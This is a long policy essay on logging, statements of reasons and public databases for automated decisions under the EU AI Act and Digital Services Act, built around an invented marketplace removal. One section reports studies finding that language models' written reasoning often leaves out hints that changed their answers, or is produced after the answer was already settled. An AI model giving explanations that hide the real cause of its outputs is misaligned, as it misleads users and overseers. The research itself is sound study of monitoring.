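The AI Act's Article 26(11) has a similar weakness in recruitment, because it requires the employer to tell applicants only that it is using a high-risk system. Once most large employers use such systems, almost every application process will include that notice. The notice could be the same whether an employer reads every application and uses software to arrange interviews, or never opens the applications that its software ranks in the bottom half. Rejected applicants need to know whether anyone read their application before the employer turned them down.

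## Keeping a log that can confirm the stated reason

An employer can tell a rejected applicant that a recruiter read the application, and the applicant has no way to check. A user who receives a statement of reasons can't check it either. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give the user the facts it relied on, but it doesn't require the service to keep a decision log, the internal record of how it reached the decision.

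Suppose the marketplace told the phone's seller that the blue cover aroused suspicion, but its software had reacted only to the price. Nobody could tell from the wording that the stated reason was false, because a marketplace that doesn't know its real reason, or wants to hide it, can write the same sentence as one that is telling the truth.

An explanation is also weaker evidence if the company writes it after the decision. Brandes draws on US administrative law, under which courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it invoked at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. Brandes wants whoever makes a decision to record it immediately, because a reader can't distinguish an accurate later account from a rationalisation. X's lawyers explained the restriction of Danny Mekić's account three months after X imposed it, and he could check their explanation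 only against X's partly redacted notes.

Even a record made immediately may be false. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The AI Act contains the closest thing in EU law to a general duty to log AI decisions, but it covers only high-risk systems. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Article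 12 does not mention confirming the reason given to a particular person. A recruitment system could arguably comply by logging errors, warnings and version changes, without recording the facts that led to an applicant's rejection.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use these entries to reconstruct much of how a mistaken match happened. The article has no such list for recruitment or credit, so companies will have to look to technical standards and to guidelines that the Commission has to write. The standards were still unfinished in September 2026, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026).

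*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. An employer that uses a recruitment system over the internet may hold only the rankings, while the provider holds the logs that could explain them.

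None of these articles entitles the affected person to see the log. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended those authorities' powers. The Commission's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give access to their systems, explain them and retain the data it needs. It can also fine them for incorrect or misleading answers. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain records through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act and must request the records from the company where necessary. An applicant who suspects discrimination could ask an equality body to obtain the evidence. The applicant could also rely on the rights to an explanation under Article 86 and to personal data under the GDPR.

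The same regulation postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that introduced a credit scoring system in 2026 could therefore keep using it for many years without being subject to these duties.

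Most consumer assistants are exempt from the AI Act's logging duty. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review), as well as biometrics and migration (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A general chatbot, writing aid or shopping assistant is ordinarily not high-risk. Nor is a companion app, unless it does something on the list, such as recognising emotions from the user's face. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, an assistant built into a regulated product is not a safety component if it only helps the user or adds convenience and its failure would not endanger anyone. Content moderation is not on the list either, so the marketplace has no duty under the Act to log what its counterfeit check did.

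An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may turn it into a high-risk system and legally become its provider. Under the amendments, the company that made the chatbot does not have to provide documentation or technical access if it has clearly ruled out such use. The employer would then have to keep a log of a system it cannot inspect.

### The cause of an output and the reason a model gives

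A language model that judges a listing can produce a verdict and an explanation. The explanation is more text from the same model, and it may or may not describe what in the input and the model's learned parameters led to the verdict. Researchers test this by changing the input, checking whether the verdict changes, and then checking whether the explanation mentions the change.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it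 is true.

Young extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of such cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and in 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's training method and family predicted the rate of acknowledgment better than its size did.

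Young also searched for keywords related to the hints. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, which models write before they answer, but in only about 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. Part of the gap may exist because answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning. A text can also mention a hint without admitting that it was decisive. The gap still matters for disclosure because users normally read the answer, which usually didn't contain the keywords.

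These percentages are rough. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three different ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also depend on the type of influence. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 was given 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Exam questions with planted hints also differ from moderation decisions, and developers have since released newer models. A marketplace therefore can't use these figures to estimate how often its own model's explanations are true, and would have to test that model on its own listings before relying on the explanations.

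Another method is to examine the model's internal activity while it writes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2026 study known as "Reasoning Theater", in which researchers used such measurements to show that models can settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning. Reasoning written after that point can't have led the model to its answer.

Written reasoning is still worth logging. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that it can be very useful for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly match the model's computation. If a model's reasoning about the phone mentions the seller's nationality, a reviewer has a strong reason to investigate, but reasoning that mentions only the blue cover is much weaker evidence that nationality played no part.

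### Classifiers and language models need different logs

A classifier gives a listing a score, and the marketplace removes the listing if the score reaches a threshold. If the marketplace saves a copy of the listing as it was when checked, along with the software version and the threshold, it can rerun the check and should get the same score of 94. That confirms how the removal came about but not the reason in the statement, because the statement mentions a blue cover and the classifier produced only a number.

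The marketplace can test the stated reason by changing one fact at a time. It can edit the photos to make the cover black, leave everything else unchanged and run the check again. If the score falls to 58, below the removal threshold of 90, the colour made the difference. If it falls only to 93, the marketplace would have removed the listing anyway, and a statement that presents the colour as the main reason is misleading.

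This test can go wrong. Editing a photo may leave traces that change the score for reasons unrelated to colour. If two facts are each sufficient for removal, changing either one alone makes no difference. The check may also depend on outside data, such as a catalogue of the manufacturer's colours, that has changed by the time the seller complains, so the marketplace has to keep the version it used.

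A marketplace could instead give a language model its counterfeit policy and ask whether the listing breaks it. The model may give a fluent explanation that cites the right section, which makes the statement of reasons easy to write, but the explanation is hard to verify. The log should contain the exact policy text and instructions, the model version and settings, and everything the model wrote, including its reasoning where the marketplace can obtain it. This would prove that nobody invented the explanation after the seller complained, but not that the model reached its verdict because of the fact in the explanation.

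Changing the colour is a useful test here too, but a language model can give different verdicts on identical input, so one rerun is weak evidence. The marketplace might submit the blue and black versions 20 times each. If the model rejects the blue phone 18 times and the black one 3 times, the colour clearly affects the verdict. Forty extra runs are reasonable for a disputed suspension, but repeating them for millions of routine removals would be expensive. A company could instead test a random sample of those removals and disclose how often the stated fact affected the result.

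Some systems can avoid much of the problem by design. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a computer program, which then works out the answer. Similarly, a marketplace could use a model only to read the colour and model number from the photos, and let ordinary code compare them with the catalogue. The code's rule would then be the real cause of the removal, although the model might still misread the colour. This works for colours and prices, but less well for questions such as whether a message is harassment, which nobody can reduce to a short program.

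For an assistant's refusal, a log can at least settle whether a separate filter blocked the request or the model itself declined.

### Recording more than the model

The cause of a bad decision often lies outside the model. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) divide automated decision-making into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and ask what records a reviewer would need at each. They take this approach from English administrative law, where there is no general duty to give reasons and courts mostly review the process behind a decision. Article 17, by contrast, requires reasons but no record of the process. A rule for AI decisions should require both, so that people know what to challenge and someone can check the stated reasons.

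In the phone case, the mistake might come from training photos that included no repaired phones, or from a manager's decision to lower the threshold before Christmas. These facts are the same for every listing that version 7.2 of the check examined, so the marketplace can record them once, in a file on that version, and refer to the file in each log record.

Cobbe and colleagues insist that organisations record what happens when they use a system, because practice tends to differ from written procedures. Suppose a marketplace's manual requires a moderator to review every removal of an item worth more than €500, but nobody does so at weekends. A log that copies "reviewed by a moderator" from the manual would be false for those weekend removals.

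They also oppose recording everything. Doing so is costly and puts privacy at risk, and a reviewer may be unable to find the relevant facts in a mass of data, which a company may intend. Records should be relevant to their likely readers, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

A company that buys its software also needs a contractual right to the supplier's records. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property.

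### A log record for the phone listing

The following log record for the removed listing is invented, like the statement it supports. The two share an identifier, so a complaint handler who has the seller's statement can find the record. The last column shows which of the marketplace's systems wrote each entry.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Statement identifier | SR-48213 | Notice system |
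| Item | Text, photos and price of the listing at 09:14 on 3 November 2026 | Listing database |
| How the case began | Routine scan of new listings; nobody had reported this one | Counterfeit check and complaints system |
| System | Counterfeit check, version 7.2 | Counterfeit check |
| Outside data | Catalogue of the manufacturer's colours, 1 November edition; usual price of similar phones, €300 | Counterfeit check |
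| Findings | Model number read from photo 3; blue cover; catalogue lists only black and white; price €90 | Counterfeit check |
| Score and threshold | 94, with removal from 90 | Counterfeit check |
| Reruns before the statement | 58 with a black cover; 91 with a price of €300 | Counterfeit check |
| Rule | Counterfeit Goods Policy, section 4.2, September 2026 version | Counterfeit check |
| People | Nobody opened the listing before its removal | Moderation tool |
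| Action | Removed in all EU countries at 09:14, with no end date | Listing database |
| Statement | Wording 12, approved by the head of counterfeit policy; sent at 09:15 | Notice system and mail server |

The reruns support the statement's use of the colour as the main reason and the price as a supporting one. The listing would have stayed up with a black cover, but the marketplace would still have removed it at a normal price, since 91 is above the threshold. If the results had been reversed, the marketplace would have had to rewrite the statement.

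Software can copy some parts of the statement from this record, but others depend on a judgement that no log entry can supply.

| Part of the statement | What the log provides | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Removal in all EU countries, with no end date | Whether a permanent removal goes too far |
| Facts | Model number, colours, prices and the absence of reports | Which facts to withhold because they would help counterfeiters |
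| Rule | Section 4.2 and its version | Whether section 4.2 covers a genuine phone with a replacement part |
| Why the listing falls under the rule | Evidence that the colour made the difference | Whether an unusual colour is a good reason to suspect a counterfeit |
| Automation | System, version and the absence of a reviewer | Nothing, if the entries are accurate |
| Known error rate | A link through the version number to the file on version 7.2 | Which removals in the sample were mistakes |

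The marketplace sent the statement within about a minute, and nobody considered this particular phone. Staff must have made the judgements earlier, when they decided that a colour missing from the catalogue suggests a counterfeit and approved a sentence saying so. The log includes the wording and the approver's role so that a reviewer can trace a bad inference to its source. If the catalogue often omits colours sold by repair shops, correcting the wording will help more sellers than restoring one listing.

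### What a company's own log cannot prove

A true record of one decision doesn't show that the company recorded all of them. Writing about this problem in AI agents, Zhao argues that a claim can be checked only if someone specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We explain every removal" fails this test. A marketplace could instead claim that, for every listing its counterfeit check removed in November 2026, the mail server recorded a statement to the seller by the removal date.

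Zhao proves that an auditor can't confirm such a claim from records that only the audited company writes. Suppose the marketplace's log contains 10,000 removals, each with a statement. The marketplace may have made only those removals, or it may have made one more that it neither logged nor explained. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was an extra removal, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

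Digital signatures and hash chains don't reveal an event that nobody wrote down. A signature shows who vouched for an entry. In a hash chain, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, which can expose later changes if an outsider holds a copy of a recent fingerprint. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. The sample is small, but the result for the omissions is what we would expect from the proof.

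Such a claim is easier to refute than to confirm. One listing that disappeared without a statement to its seller is enough to refute it, provided the record of sent statements is complete.

An auditor therefore needs a second record, kept by a system that the team under review does not control. In the phone example, the auditor could use the listing database to find removals missing from the counterfeit check's log, and the mail server to find missing statements. For an AI assistant, every request might pass through a gateway that records which model answered it. The auditor could then compare these records with the notices sent to users to find undisclosed model switches.

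Zhao accepts another team in the same company as an independent writer if the audited team cannot alter the records that team writes. That is reasonable for an internal audit, but a regulator investigating the whole company would want records from outside it. Zhao has not tested the method, and the worked example, about an agent that sends emails, uses invented records.

A second writer's record can confirm that something happened, but usually not why. The listing database can prove that the phone's listing came down at 09:14, but only rerunning the decision can test whether the blue cover was the cause. No log can show what a moderator understood. In Zhao's example, a user clicked to confirm an email, and the record shows only that someone using that account clicked.

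### Private conversations in the log

The phone listing was public, so keeping a copy has little effect on the seller's privacy. A log of an assistant's decisions, however, may contain medical questions, legal problems and details about people who never used the service. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records can expose people if they leak and may interest law enforcement or surveillance programmes. Deleting the conversation does not remove the whole risk. If a nurse asks about a fatal dose, a log entry with the nurse's name and the label "refused: self-harm" could be damaging on its own.

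*AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for companies' retention schedules. Most consumer assistants have no such minimum, and the GDPR requires every company to delete personal data it no longer needs. A provider can so delete the evidence for a refusal early and cite privacy as its reason. A rule for AI decisions should set its own retention period, so that providers cannot decide alone how long to keep the evidence.

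That period should depend on how long the user needs the evidence. Someone whose account is closed may need weeks to find help and can no longer open the conversations. The provider should keep the passages it relied on, with enough context to test its reason, for at least six months and until any complaint is over. The Digital Services Act also gives platform users at least six months to complain. The provider does not need to keep the rest of the user's conversations for this purpose.

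Providers have less reason to retain records of refusals, because refusals are far more numerous and most users can respond immediately. The provider could delete the logged text when the user deletes the conversation, or after 30 days, and keep only the time, rule and system version without the user's name. The notice could include a button to preserve the conversation for a complaint. Some users will realise too late that they needed it, and it doesn't help other people mentioned in the conversation, but this is better than keeping every refused question for half a year.

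The provider could also keep a fingerprint of the deleted text. A user who saved a copy could then prove that it was the text the system received. The provider should mix a random code into the calculation and give the code to the user without keeping it. Otherwise, anyone with access to the log could guess a short question and check the guess against the fingerprint. If neither side has the text, nobody can use the fingerprint or rerun the decision to test the stated reason.

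A gateway acting as a second writer to the log could record only the time, the model and the statement identifier, since Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the claim. It does not need to store the conversation. Within the provider, only the people handling a complaint should be able to open the text of the conversation, and the system should record each time they do.

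## Publishing the statements in a shared database

The phone's seller knows why one listing came down, but no one outside the marketplace can tell from that statement whether the same check has removed thousands of other repaired phones. To make such patterns visible, Article 24(5) of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send their decisions and statements of reasons to the European Commission "without undue delay", for a public, machine-readable database. Platforms must ensure that these submissions contain no personal data.

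Under Recital 66, the database is meant to enable scrutiny of platforms' moderation decisions and monitoring of illegal content online. Both purposes serve the public rather than the individual user, who already has the statement. The recital also calls for a standard format, and for real-time updates where these are technically possible and proportionate to the platform's means.

### From the seller's notice to the public entry

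The marketplace first has to remove personal data from the seller's statement. Deleting the seller's name, account name and the link to the listing is easy. But the title "Used phone, 128 GB, blue", the price of €90 and the exact date could lead someone to a saved copy of the listing, and from there to the seller. The marketplace could drop the title and replace the price with "far below the usual price". It should keep the mention of the blue cover, because without it the public could not see what the check had reacted to.

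The marketplace's software then sends the entry to the Commission's software through a programming interface, which accepts batches of up to 100 entries. Small platforms can fill in a web form instead. According to the European Commission's technical manual, automatic checks reject an entry if it lacks a required field, contains a value not on the permitted list, or reuses an identifier from an earlier entry. If one entry fails, the database rejects the whole batch, and the marketplace has to correct and resend it. The checks don't verify the facts behind an entry, such as whether the phone was blue.

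The manual lets each platform choose its own identifiers, so the marketplace can reuse SR-48213, the number on the seller's statement. The seller could then find the public entry and compare it with the notice. Accepted entries become public the next day, so if the marketplace sends this one on 3 November 2026, anyone can read it on 4 November.

### The 35 attributes

An entry has 35 possible attributes, which the table sorts into groups. The last column contains the invented entry for the phone.

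| Group | Number | What every entry must contain | Entry for the phone listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | 7 | At least one restriction on visibility, payments, service or account | Removal of content |
| Ground | 7 | Illegality or breach of terms, with the rule and an explanation | Breach of terms; Counterfeit Goods Policy, section 4.2; "The colour suggests that the manufacturer did not make this phone" |
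| Facts | 1 | A text of up to 5,000 characters | "A photo shows a model number on a blue back cover. The manufacturer never sold this model in blue. The price is far below the usual price." |
| Content | 4 | Type of content | Product |
| Category | 4 | One main category | Intellectual property infringements; keyword "trademark infringements" |
| Territory | 1 | Countries in the EU or European Economic Area | All 27 EU countries |
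| Dates | 6 | Date of posting and start of the restriction | 3 November 2026 for both, with no end date |
| Source | 2 | Whether the platform acted on a notice or its own initiative | Own initiative |
| Automation | 2 | Automated detection and automated decision | Yes; fully automated |
| Identifier | 1 | A code unique within the platform | SR-48213 |

Eleven of the 35 attributes are always mandatory. A platform must also report at least one measure, name the rule it applied and explain why the content falls under that rule, so the shortest valid entry fills 14 attributes. The language of the content, a link to the rule and the identity of the person who reported the content are optional.

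On 1 July 2025 the European Commission revised the database format to match the new template for transparency reports. The Commission notes that the shared categories let outsiders compare the database with the reports. The revision added categories such as cyber violence and consumer information infringements, dropped the separate category for pornography, and renamed the catch-all "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Earlier entries keep their old labels, so a researcher who compares 2024 with 2026 has to match the old categories to the new ones.

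The database omits the content itself, personal data and information on redress. It also has no field for a later reversal, so if the seller produces a repair receipt and the marketplace restores the listing, the public entry cannot show that the listing was restored.

### 21 million entries a day

The European Commission's *Welcome to the DSA Transparency Database* page showed 3,804,771,378 entries from 367 active platforms over 180 days in 2026. That is about 21 million a day. Spending ten seconds on each entry would require more than 7,000 people working eight hours a day.

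The six-month total varies widely, as the counts on the European Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* page show.

| Date of the entries on display | Entries in the previous six months | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | 10,696,098,863 | 59 million |
| 23 June 2026 | 2,420,441,145 | 13 million |
| 26 August 2026 | 3,740,609,491 | 21 million |

Google Shopping files most of the entries in the database, and TikTok, Facebook, Pinterest, Amazon and AliExpress file most of the rest. According to Maynard, nearly all of Google Shopping's entries concern product listings that it rejected as outside the scope of its service. A change in Google Shopping's practice could move the total by billions, so the 77% fall in the European Commission's count between April 2025 and June 2026 does not show that platforms moderated less.

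In November 2026, Brandes found 396 platforms listed in the database's search filter. Some may be dormant, so the figure does not necessarily mean that 29 more platforms had started filing. Many platforms file rarely. If the 60 largest filers account for 99.97% of entries, as Maynard calculates, the other 307 active platforms filed about 1.1 million entries in six months, an average of about 20 a day each.

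### What disappears, and when

The European Commission keeps entries searchable for 180 days and available in downloadable daily files for 540 days. It then moves the files to internal storage. It keeps aggregated statistics on its dashboard for five years. The phone entry would stop being searchable in early May 2027 and would leave the public files in late April 2028.

Researchers can follow the number of counterfeit removals for five years, but they have only 18 months to download the full files that show whether marketplaces' explanations improved. If the Commission applies its policy as written, it will remove the last daily files in the format used before July 2025 from public download in December 2026. Anyone who wants to study the wording over a longer period has to save the full files before then, because the smaller "light" files omit the facts, the explanations and the territory.

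Storage is a constraint. Maynard puts the complete files at about four terabytes, while the Commission's monthly aggregates take up about seven megabytes each. But keeping a random sample of complete entries long term would take little space and preserve the wording that the aggregates omit.

Researchers can also query the database through the European Commission's *Research API*, which opened in February 2025. Each query returns at most 1,000 rows, and the API covers only the last six months. It can count entries across that whole period, so it is suitable for answering questions such as how many counterfeit removals each marketplace reported, but not for collecting every explanation.

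### What pooled entries have made visible

Because every platform files to the same database, outsiders can check whether each one files on time. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million entries that eight large social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the day of the decision, and YouTube a day later. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and X's was 30.9. X filed on only four of the first 56 days. Delays as long as TikTok's and X's are hard to reconcile with the requirement to file "without undue delay", and they make the database far from real time for some platforms.

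The database also lets researchers ask questions that a single user could not have asked. Pinterest filed almost two entries for every active user in that half-year, up from about half an entry per user in its first data. It restricted content a median of 372 days after it was posted. Trujillo and colleagues found the increase odd, and the entries do not show what caused it. Papaevangelou and Votta had earlier used pooled entries to compare restrictions between countries.

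Campaigners have used the entries as evidence. GFF attached published Facebook entries to its complaint about generic reasons, which it could hardly have done if Meta had published only totals. Individual entries are useful even when they are poor, because a regulator can hold a company to the reasons it published.

Officials have so far said more about the database's purpose than about what they have learned from it. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission discussed the database with very large platforms, search engines and national regulators. Its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* reports that the discussion covered category labels, data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the transparency reports.

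### What critics say the database fails to show

*EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is the most detailed policy critique. ITIF, a US think tank generally sceptical of European technology regulation, examined 57.4 million decisions from a single day, 31 July 2024, and made four recommendations in 2025.

ITIF first asked the Commission to replace "scope of platform service", a category that covered nearly 90% of the entries. The Commission has since renamed it, but the renamed category was still the most common one in 2026. ITIF is right that the label explains little. However, its report is about social media, and its data covers all platforms. A marketplace that rejects an unsuitable product listing is not concealing a decision about political speech.

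ITIF also wanted to split "illegal or harmful speech" into two categories, and to make platforms report whether they had applied the law or their own terms. It wrongly claimed that the database had no data on this. The ground of the decision is a mandatory field, and combining it with the category already separates the two kinds of speech. But the separation is imperfect, because a platform that removes illegal content under its own terms can report just the breach of terms. An optional field lets it add that the content was also illegal, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Snapchat used it systematically.

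The fourth recommendation was to report whether a restriction also applied outside the EU. The criticism is correct here because the territory field accepts only European countries, so a worldwide removal looks the same as a purely European one. ITIF wants to know whether European law limits speech elsewhere, and a single yes-or-no field would help answer that and take little effort to add.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) argues that the lack of information about the moderated content limits research into harm on platforms. Researchers can count the removals of suspected counterfeit phones, for example, but can't look at the phones. The Commission answers that researchers can request the content under Article 40 of the Act. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*, the Commission adopted the detailed rules on 2 July 2025. They cover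 only very large platforms and search engines, and applicants must prove an institutional affiliation and independence from commercial interests, so a journalist can't use them to examine removals by a small marketplace.

The format also requires platforms to give a type of content even when they have restricted an account, so Meta chose "other" for more than three quarters of its entries and described them as accounts. Trujillo and colleagues support a separate field for the target of the decision. A rule for AI providers would need that field from the start, because they may restrict an account, a file, a conversation or a single answer.

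These critics mostly want better entries rather than an end to the duty. ITIF warns that platforms waste resources on statements that reveal little, but it proposes requiring more detail. After the December workshop, the Commission said that monitoring the transparency rules remained a priority.

### Publishing decisions about private conversations

The phone listing was public before the marketplace removed it, so its entry reveals little about the seller. An entry about a conversation with an AI assistant would reveal something about a private exchange. Article 24(5) avoids most such cases because it applies only to online platforms. Extending the publication requirement to assistants would remove that protection.

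Deleting names would not be enough to anonymise a statement. If an entry stated that a nurse at an island clinic had asked about a fatal dose of a heart drug on the night of 4 November, colleagues might recognise the nurse. The detail that makes a statement useful to its recipient can identify that person to others, so a provider should not simply copy the statement into a public database. If the provider published identifying details by mistake, it could not reliably withdraw them, because others may already have downloaded the entry.

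The number of entries could also be much larger. If 100 million people each sent one provider's assistant 20 requests a day, and the provider refused or redirected 2% of them, it would have to submit 40 million entries a day, almost twice the database's daily average in 2026. AI agents could add many more, since they may send dozens of requests to complete one task.

### Full publication, samples or aggregates

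| | Full publication | Random sample | Aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | Anyone can look for a particular decision or a rare mistake | People can read real reasons and estimate how common a problem is | Anyone can follow totals over time |
| Main weakness | Too many entries to read | Rare mistakes and missing entries go unnoticed | Nobody can judge the individual reasons |
| Privacy | Software has to find personal data in every text | People can check each text before publication | Safest, if the provider withholds very small counts |

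A researcher needs only 10,000 randomly chosen entries to estimate a share such as 43% to within about one percentage point. Taking up to 1,000 entries from each of the 367 platforms would produce at most 367,000 entries instead of 3.8 billion, and Google Shopping would no longer dominate the data. But a sample of 10,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including a fault that affected one decision in 100,000.

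The provider should not choose the sample. It could give the regulator a list of identifiers for all its decisions that month, and the regulator could draw from the list at random. This would stop the provider from writing better reasons for the cases it expected others to read. To find decisions missing from the list, the regulator would still need a second record, such as one from the gateway that handles every request.

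Statements about public material, such as a user-built assistant in a store, can be published in full, much as in the phone example. Account closures are also few enough to publish individually. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 average about 63,000 a day. Because many closures concern private conversations, the public entry should give the measure, the rule, the system version and the use of automation, but leave out the description of the facts. The regulator could publish a small sample of those descriptions after people have checked them for identifying details.

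Refusals and model switches are better reported as aggregates. A provider could publish monthly totals by rule and system version, and state whether a filter or the model itself refused. Vetted researchers could read a random sample in a secure environment, because totals can't show whether the refusals were justified. Users could also publish their own notices. These would be useful examples but wouldn't show how often a problem occurs, because people with a grievance are more likely to publish.

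Publishing decisions on jobs and loans needs still more care. If a small firm publishes an entry for each rejected applicant, colleagues may guess who was rejected. Publishing totals for each recruitment system, across all the employers that use it, would protect applicants better and could reveal a fault that no single employer has enough applicants to notice.

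## Checking whether the published entries are accurate

Published totals can reveal a fault in a recruitment system only if employers report them truthfully. The DSA Transparency Database also depends on truthful reporting. Each platform writes its own entries, the Commission's software checks only their format, and outsiders cannot see the posts that the entries describe.

Outsiders can look for contradictions by comparing the fields within an entry, comparing a platform's entries with its transparency report, or checking whether the entries change after real-world events. The largest platforms must also pay an auditor, who has access to records that the public never sees.

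### Contradictions within the entries

A platform that marks content as illegal has to name the law. Kaushal and colleagues found 261,458 entries marked this way in their sample from November 2023. For all of its entries, Facebook gave section 3.2 of its terms of service, which is a contract, as the legal ground. X mostly gave internal labels such as "NsfwAdultContent", and AliExpress usually wrote just "Illegal Content". None of these is a law, though the posts may well have been illegal.

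A reader can find such contradictions only where a platform has written something specific. Google Shopping described the facts with the same standard text in 99.5% of its entries, and TikTok did so with its own standard text in 98.5%. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts. "This content was determined to violate terms of use" fits every removal, so no evidence about a particular post could prove it wrong.

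Dates are easier to test. Trujillo and colleagues examined the 353 million entries that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. TikTok dated 89% of its decisions to the day the user posted the content, which is plausible because it reported full automation for 92% of its entries. X reported making every decision by hand on the day of posting, a pattern that Papaevangelou and Votta also found. Its staff would have had to find and judge each of 466,400 items within hours of its posting.

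Some contradictions have innocent explanations. Snapchat credited several hundred decisions to "trusted flaggers", the organisations that national regulators appoint to report illegal content, before any regulator had appointed one. Snapchat already ran its own programme under the same name.

Outside knowledge can also reveal a missing type of entry. None of the 353 million entries recorded a restriction on payments, although YouTube is known to decide which videos may earn money. In Kaushal and colleagues' sample, which also included shops and app stores, every payment restriction came from Amazon. It is hard to believe that the social media platforms had stopped restricting payments in the EU, so they were probably not reporting it.

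Averages calculated from the dates can mislead. Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms took a mean of 458 days to restrict content posted before the database opened on 25 September 2023, but only 3.9 days for content posted afterwards, which they describe as a significant speeding up. Their sample ended on 28 November, so the newer content could be at most 64 days old, and its average would have been far lower even if no platform had become faster.

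Later data show little improvement. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of the early tests on entries from late July to October 2024. On average, the eight platforms put 41.0% of these entries in the catch-all category "scope of platform service", compared with 42.7% of the early ones. YouTube and Snapchat used the category much less, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. X still dated its decisions to the day of posting and marked 99% of them as manual.

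They also found impossible dates. On 10 May 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 entries that dated the restriction before the user had published the content. These were only about 0.1% of TikTok's entries for the day, but a researcher who selects entries by date could end up with a sample full of them. Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn made the same mistake. Software could catch it by comparing the two date fields.

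The contradictions about automation remained after the Commission revised the format in July 2025. In the second half of that year, X still marked nearly all its entries as manual, and Facebook and Instagram still marked none as fully automated. Brandes found in November 2026 that vague explanations also persist.

### Comparing entries with transparency reports

Article 15 requires services to publish the number of restrictions they imposed, sorted by type of violation, type of restriction and how they found the content. When a marketplace removes a phone listing on its own initiative, it should submit one entry to the database and add one to the count in its next report. Over the reporting period, the number of entries should roughly match the count.

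In 2023, comparing platforms' reports with their database entries was laborious and approximate, because platforms chose their own formats and categories and their reports covered different periods. Trujillo and colleagues copied the figures by hand and found gaps too large to be explained by the different dates. X reported 2.05 million actions in 54 days, about eight times as many per day as it submitted to the database. TikTok reported that 45% of the content it removed in September 2023, excluding advertisements, was removed automatically, but the figure in its database entries for a partly overlapping period was 95%.

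Implementing Regulation 2024/2835, the European Commission's standard template, made the comparison much easier because services now fill in the same machine-readable tables for fixed periods. They may correct a report later but must mark each version and keep all versions public for at least five years. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the first harmonised reports appeared in February 2026. A second set followed in August.

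Trujillo and colleagues compared the first set with 630 million database entries from July to December 2025. In the table, "own initiative" covers restrictions imposed for breaches of the platform's terms without a prior official order or notice. "After notices" covers restrictions that followed an Article 16 report of illegal content from anyone other than a trusted flagger.

| Platform | Own initiative: database | Own initiative: report | After notices: database | After notices: report |
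|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
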